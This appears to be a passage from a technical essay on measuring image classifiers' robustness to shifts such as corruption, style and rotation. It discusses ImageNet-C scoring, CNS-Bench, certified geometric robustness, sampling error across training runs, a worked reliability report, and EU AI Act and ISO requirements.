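Versions with lower torsion and higher curvature were more accurate on shifted images, with rank correlations of −0.88 for torsion and +0.68 for curvature. But two simpler measures correlated slightly more strongly with this accuracy: how unevenly the features spread over different directions (+0.93) and their average size (−0.91).

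These correlations are measured across versions of a network from a single training run, during which accuracy changes greatly. Almost anything that changes steadily as a network learns will then correlate with robustness, as test accuracy does in the experiments of Miller and colleagues. Hazratian and Zia don't list ordinary test accuracy among the measures they compare. In one of their tests, the version with the highest accuracy on the shifted images, 89.75%, came from epoch 199, the latest in the results. Selecting by torsion gives that version, but so does always taking the latest one. Selecting by curvature gives a version with 71.25%, and selecting by a score that combines the two gives one with 86.25%.

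Hazratian and Zia intend the combined score for ranking versions within a run, not for comparing unrelated models. This leaves open the harder problem from the random-seed experiments of telling which of two fully trained networks with the same test accuracy is more robust.

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) record how often each connection between a network's units makes a large contribution for images of each class, then measure how much these frequencies differ between classes. Larger differences should make it harder for a small change to an image to switch the network's prediction from one class to another.

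| Network | Class separation, ImageNet | Class separation, drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 |

An Inception v3 that had memorised random labels had a separation of only 0.012 on ImageNet, so the measure distinguishes learning from memorising. Separation fell in all three properly trained networks when the images changed from photographs to renditions. Three networks are too few to show whether separation predicts robustness, but their ranking differed between the two sets of images. Inception v3 separated the classes best on photographs, and ResNet50 did so on renditions.

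## Measuring a classifier's reliability in practice

Neither test accuracy nor any internal measurement proposed so far reliably shows which of two well-trained networks is more robust, so comparing their robustness requires testing both on transformed images. Even then, the ranking can depend on the scoring method.

### Error under shift and loss of accuracy

Many robustness tests take their scoring from ImageNet-C. To make it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths each. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a classifier's error rate under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the corruption error divides by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet:

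$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{relative } \mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_s \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The first score counts all errors on corrupted images, while the relative score counts only the errors that the corruption adds. Two invented classifiers, tested at a single corruption strength, show how the scores can lead to different conclusions.

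| | Ordinary error | Error under shift | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 45% | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Classifier A | 10% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Classifier B | 25% | 35% | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Classifier A makes fewer mistakes than B on both kinds of image, so at this shift strength it is the better choice for any mix of the two. But the shift lowers A's accuracy by 20 points and B's by only 10, so B has the better relative score. That could matter if the shift is stronger in use than in the test. If errors kept growing at the same rate, doubling the strength would raise A's error to 50% and B's to 45%.

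A classifier can also get a good relative score without being accurate. A classifier that labels every digit a 3 is wrong just as often after a rotation as before, so its relative error is zero.

Real networks show the same disagreement. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, ordinary error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and average corruption error fell from 1 to 0.77. The relative error did not improve, which Hendrycks and Dietterich take as a sign that robustness itself declined. The gain under corruption came with the gain in ordinary accuracy, as we would expect from accuracy on the line. There were exceptions, such as ResNet-18, which had a higher ordinary error than VGG-19 (30.2% against 27.6%) but a lower corruption error (0.85 against 0.89).

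ImageNet-C includes almost no geometric change, but its companion, ImageNet-P, has short clips in which a photograph slides one pixel at a time, rotates, tilts or changes size. Hendrycks and Dietterich score these by flip probability, the share of pairs of successive frames in which the predicted label changes. This is one minus the consistency for a single small step. Even a flip probability of 3% amounts to about one label change per 31-frame clip.

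### CNS-Bench and shifts of graded strength

Photographs collected for robustness tests usually either have a nuisance, such as snow, or don't. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench* to vary the amount of a nuisance like this while keeping the rest of the picture much the same. They made the images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text description. The test covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, eight of them styles (such as cartoon, tattoo and pencil sketch) and six of them weather or airborne dust. Its 192,168 images are divided equally among six strengths from 0 to 2.5. They ran more than 40 classifiers on it.

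#### Controlling the strength

For every pair of class and shift, Dünkel and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the diffusion model's weights that moves its output from, say, "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow". If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta$ for the adapter, the model that draws the picture has weights

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\Delta,$$

and $s$ sets the strength. Starting from the same noise with a larger $s$ gives a similar scene with more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the steps, because changes made that early would alter the layout of the picture.

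Unlike an angle, the strength $s$ has no natural unit. "Snow at strength 2" is therefore not the same amount of change as "cartoon at strength 2", and it doesn't correspond to a measured depth of snow. Still, raising $s$ by 0.5 brought the picture closer to the description of the shift in 73% of cases, according to an automatic measure. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the pictures at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.5.

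#### Removing pictures that have lost their class

A strong adapter can turn a saxophone into something nobody would call a saxophone. Leaving such pictures in the test makes every classifier look worse than it is. An overly strict filter makes classifiers look better than they are, because it also removes pictures that are merely difficult.

The filter applies four checks to each picture. Two measure how well the picture matches the written class name, one with the shift included in the description and one without. The other two measure how far the picture's features are from those of the unshifted version, one using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images to captions, and the other using features from DINOv2. The filter removes any picture that fails two or more checks.

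On images that people had labelled, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only the match with the class name removed 90% of the bad images and 36% of the good ones. In a final check of 300 randomly chosen images, people found three that no longer showed their class. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%.

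#### Failure points

The failure point of an image is the smallest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\},$$

where $X(s)$ is the picture at strength $s$ and $c$ its correct class. It resembles the smallest label-changing transformation that Manitest looks for, but the search follows a single path and the label has to be wrong, not just different. With six strengths, the test can place a failure point only to within half a unit, and it can miss a brief failure in between.

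The distribution of failure points shows whether a classifier deteriorates slowly or suddenly. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but many occurred at once under the cartoon style at strength 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have started labelling images as "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, many of those labels count as errors on the test but are not unreasonable descriptions of the picture.

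#### Rankings

The ranking of the classifiers depended on the type of shift and its strength. ViT, a plain vision transformer, lost less accuracy than its competitors under a weak painting style but more under a strong one. Under the cartoon style, however, the ranking stayed the same at every strength.

The table gives accuracy averaged over all 14 shifts. DeiT3 is a vision transformer with a modern training recipe.

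| Strength | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3-B | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| 2 | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| **Corruption error** | 0.359 | 0.396 | 0.420 |
| **Relative corruption error** | 0.686 | 0.610 | 0.230 |

ConvNeXt was at least as accurate as DeiT3 at every nuisance strength, but Dünkel and colleagues conclude that it is less robust despite its higher ordinary accuracy. It is less robust by relative error, but it lost more accuracy only because it started two points higher. Its plain corruption error is also lower, and it did better than DeiT3 when they subtracted the accuracy expected from the linear trend. On real ImageNet photographs, the two are practically tied, at 83.8% and 83.7%. These results give no reason to prefer DeiT3 for snowy pictures.

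CLIP is a better example of a classifier that degrades gracefully. It was six points behind ConvNeXt on unshifted images but two points ahead under the strongest shift, a reversal that a single average would not show.

Larger DeiT3 models generally had lower relative errors, from 0.747 for the small one to 0.582 for the largest, but Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to their higher ordinary accuracy rather than their size. The training method also mattered. A ViT trained on ImageNet with labels had a relative error of 0.926, while one that first learned from the same images without labels, using MoCo v3, had 0.669.

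#### Limits

The pictures come from a diffusion model, so a classifier may fail because of a quirk of the generator. Adding "heavy snow" may also change other features that often appear with snow in the generator's training data. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reduced the first problem by adapting the diffusion model to ImageNet's pictures of each class, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted pictures from 68% to 74%.

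A ResNet-50 trained on ten classes of real photographs scored 68% on real pictures with snow, fog or rain, but about 95% on generated ones up to strength 1.5. The real pictures were also lower in quality and had more partly hidden objects, which may explain much of the gap. Training a ResNet-50 partly on the generated pictures did raise its accuracy on a separate collection of drawings and other renditions from 27% to 38%.

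The filter may favour CLIP and DINOv2 classifiers because it discards pictures whose CLIP or DINOv2 features have changed a lot. These families include the classifiers with the lowest relative errors. Their large training sets are probably the main reason for their lead, but the filter could also contribute.

None of the 14 shifts is geometric. The adapters are meant to preserve the object's shape and position, so a classifier could do well on CNS-Bench and still fail on rotated images. But testers can easily use graded strengths and failure points for rotation too, with the angle as the strength and no need for a generator.

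### Certified robustness over a continuous range

Even a grid search tests only some of the angles in a range. Certification proves that the label stays correct for every angle in that range.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a method called Super-DeepG, which they developed with aircraft runway detection in mind. For rotation, it works as follows:

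1. Cut the range of angles into short intervals, for example of one degree.
2. For each pixel, compute its brightness at several angles in the interval, and draw one straight line just below these values and another just above.
3. Work out how fast the gap between the brightness and each line can change, and move the lines apart until the brightness cannot cross them anywhere in the interval.
4. Carry these limits through the network, layer by layer, to find the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label.
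5. Certify the image if the correct label wins in every interval.

The third step makes the result a proof. Suppose the program checks a pixel's brightness every 0.2 degrees and finds it at least 0.02 above the lower line at each checked angle. If that gap can change by at most 0.3 per degree, it can shrink by up to 0.03 within the 0.1 degrees on either side of a checked angle. The brightness might then dip 0.01 below the line, so the program lowers the line by 0.01.

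As with the method of Batten and colleagues, the proof can fail for a network that is in fact robust. Certification can therefore understate robustness, whereas a search can overstate it:

$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; W_R(f) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a grid search}.$$

On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues used intervals of 1 degree to certify 98% of the test digits for all rotations up to 30 degrees either way. The network's accuracy on the same digits when upright was also 98%, so the method certified every digit it could have. With intervals of 6 degrees, it certified only 86% for the same network, so the 12-point drop came entirely from looser limits.

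On CIFAR-10, the method certified 65% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 74%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 18% for rotations up to 5 degrees. Each figure comes from 100 images, so the 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. With networks trained specifically for certification and 10,000 test images, the certified share was 94.3% on MNIST and 63.1% on CIFAR-10 over the same ranges.

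Super-DeepG's main advance is speed: it took 0.4 seconds per digit to produce the same MNIST result that took an earlier method, DeepG, 211 seconds. But the published certificates cover rotation, shift, scaling and slant separately, so they do not rule out errors that appear only when an image is both rotated and shifted. Many of the errors that Engstrom and colleagues found were of this kind.

#### Camera movement

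Rotating a flat picture does not reproduce the change in perspective from turning a camera sideways. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend this kind of proof to camera movement in front of flat objects such as road signs and runways. They certified the following shares of 100 MNIST digits as the camera turned sideways.

| Turn of up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
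|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Despite the last figure, the network may still read some digits correctly after a 10-degree turn. Durand and colleagues note that large movements are harder to enclose between straight lines, and that splitting the range usually helps, as it did for Super-DeepG.

They also tested a classifier for telling a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. They describe this as limited robustness, but the classifier may also be robust on images they could not certify. Measuring how often such small movements change its answer would require a search for actual failures.

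#### Statistical certificates

Some certificates hold only with a stated probability. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label leads the others by a wide enough margin, then, with the stated probability, no small change to the image will change the label returned.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, shape the noise to follow natural variation. They find the 500 training images most similar to the input and add the most noise in the directions in which those images differ most. If 100 noisy copies of the input all get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence at least 93.3% of all possible noisy copies would get that label. The label is then safe for changes up to 1.5 times the noise level, measured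 relative to the variation among the similar images.

At a noise level of 0.5, the new method certified 92% of 100 face pictures for a network that detects smiles, compared with 45% for ordinary noise. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the same noise level adds a different total amount of noise in each case. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure rather than the original network, and the directions of variation need not include rotation or shift. A user who has to guarantee correct classification at any tilt up to 10 degrees still needs a method like Super-DeepG.

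### Small samples and single training runs

Splitting results by angle gives more detail but makes the results more vulnerable to chance. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) report being misled in this way in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* They studied point clouds, sets of points that a laser scanner or depth camera measures on an object's surface. They wanted to know how far ordinary networks trained on widely rotated objects fall behind RIConv++, a network designed to be insensitive to rotation.

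Researchers rotated each test object in steps of 10 degrees about four axes. In a first version with 30 objects, the ordinary networks seemed to fall behind only beyond an angle between 10 and 110 degrees, depending on the axis. With 300 objects, these crossover angles disappeared. One of the ordinary networks, PointNet++, was 10.3 points behind with no rotation and 6.7 to 13.3 points behind at every angle.

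With 30 objects, each answer changes the measured accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. If the true accuracies are 93% and 83% and the two networks' errors are unrelated, the measured gap has a standard error of about 8 points. The better network would then score no higher than the other at about 15% of the angles. This is likely to happen at several of the 36 angles, and it is easy to read a pattern into those results.

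Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 images, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,500. Extra transformations of the same images are a poor substitute for new images, for the same reason that undermined the error bound in the 2016 dropout paper.

A large test set reduces the uncertainty from the choice of test examples, but not the variation between training runs. Chowdhury and colleagues trained every network three times from different random seeds and tested each version on corrupted point clouds. RIConv++ beat PointNet++ by 2.2 points in the first round and trailed it by 0.5 and 2.3 points in the next two. The first and last differences were both statistically significant, in opposite directions. A confidence interval from one training run describes that trained network and is a poor guide to how another network trained the same way would perform.

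A single average over corruptions can be misleading, so a buyer who cares about rotation needs the result for rotation. Additional training on rotated, noisy and partly hidden objects raised accuracy by 13.4 points on simulated laser scans and 10.5 points on partly hidden objects, but changed most of the other results by only a point or two.

### A worked report for one classifier

The following report describes a hypothetical classifier of package labels, tested on 2,000 images. The designer expects workers to hold the camera nearly level, so in the report's nuisance distribution the angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, cut off at 30 degrees either way. The picture is also shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction, with all shifts equally likely.

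| Measure | Transformations per image | Result | 95% confidence interval | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | None | 97.0% | 96.2–97.7% | 96.8–97.1% |
| Average-case accuracy | One random draw from the stated distribution | 91.0% | 89.7–92.2% | 88.9–91.6% |
| Consistency | The same draw | 92.5% | 91.3–93.6% | 90.4–93.1% |
| Worst-case accuracy | Grid of 775, up to 30° and 3 pixels | 62.0% | 59.9–64.1% | 55–66% |
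| Certified share | Every rotation and shift in that range | 48.0% | 45.8–50.2% | 41–50% |

If the stated distribution is realistic, the error rate in use will be about 9%, three times the rate on the test set. Because the two accuracies come from the same images, we can measure the drop more precisely than either accuracy. Suppose 130 answers changed from right to wrong under the transformation and 10 changed from wrong to right. The net loss is 120 answers, or 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points.

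The true worst-case accuracy on these 2,000 images lies between the certified 48% and the 62% measured on the grid. Reporting both figures shows the uncertainty between them, which the confidence intervals alone do not show.

The last column matters to anyone who plans to retrain the classifier. The five versions are almost identical in test accuracy but differ by up to 11 points in worst-case accuracy. The manufacturer should therefore test the version it ships, not an earlier one trained the same way.

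Another user may hold the camera differently, so the report should also give accuracy by angle. Suppose accuracy is 93% for tilts below 10 degrees, 85% for tilts of 10 to 20 degrees, and 60% for tilts of 20 to 30 degrees. These average 91% when weighted by the stated distribution, but a user whose pictures are split evenly among the three ranges should expect about 79%.

The 60% is the least certain of these figures. Only about 24 of the 2,000 random draws exceed 20 degrees, so the margin of error is close to 20 percentage points either way. A better design tests the same number of images in each band, so that rare angles get enough images, and then weights the results by how often each band occurs. Users can then apply the frequencies they expect in their own images.

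### Rules and standards

The European Union's AI Act lists accuracy and robustness separately. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 13, their instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness for which the provider has tested the system. Neither article sets a minimum score or lists transformations, so the provider of an image classifier must decide which tilts and shifts to test and how likely each one is.

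The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, the family of techniques that includes Super-DeepG.

Durand and colleagues chose the runway classifier as a low-criticality application, in line with guidance on machine learning that the US and European aviation safety authorities published in 2024. Its criticality is low because it only informs the pilot's decision to land or go around. Even for this role, they could not certify 99% of the test images against a rotation of one degree.
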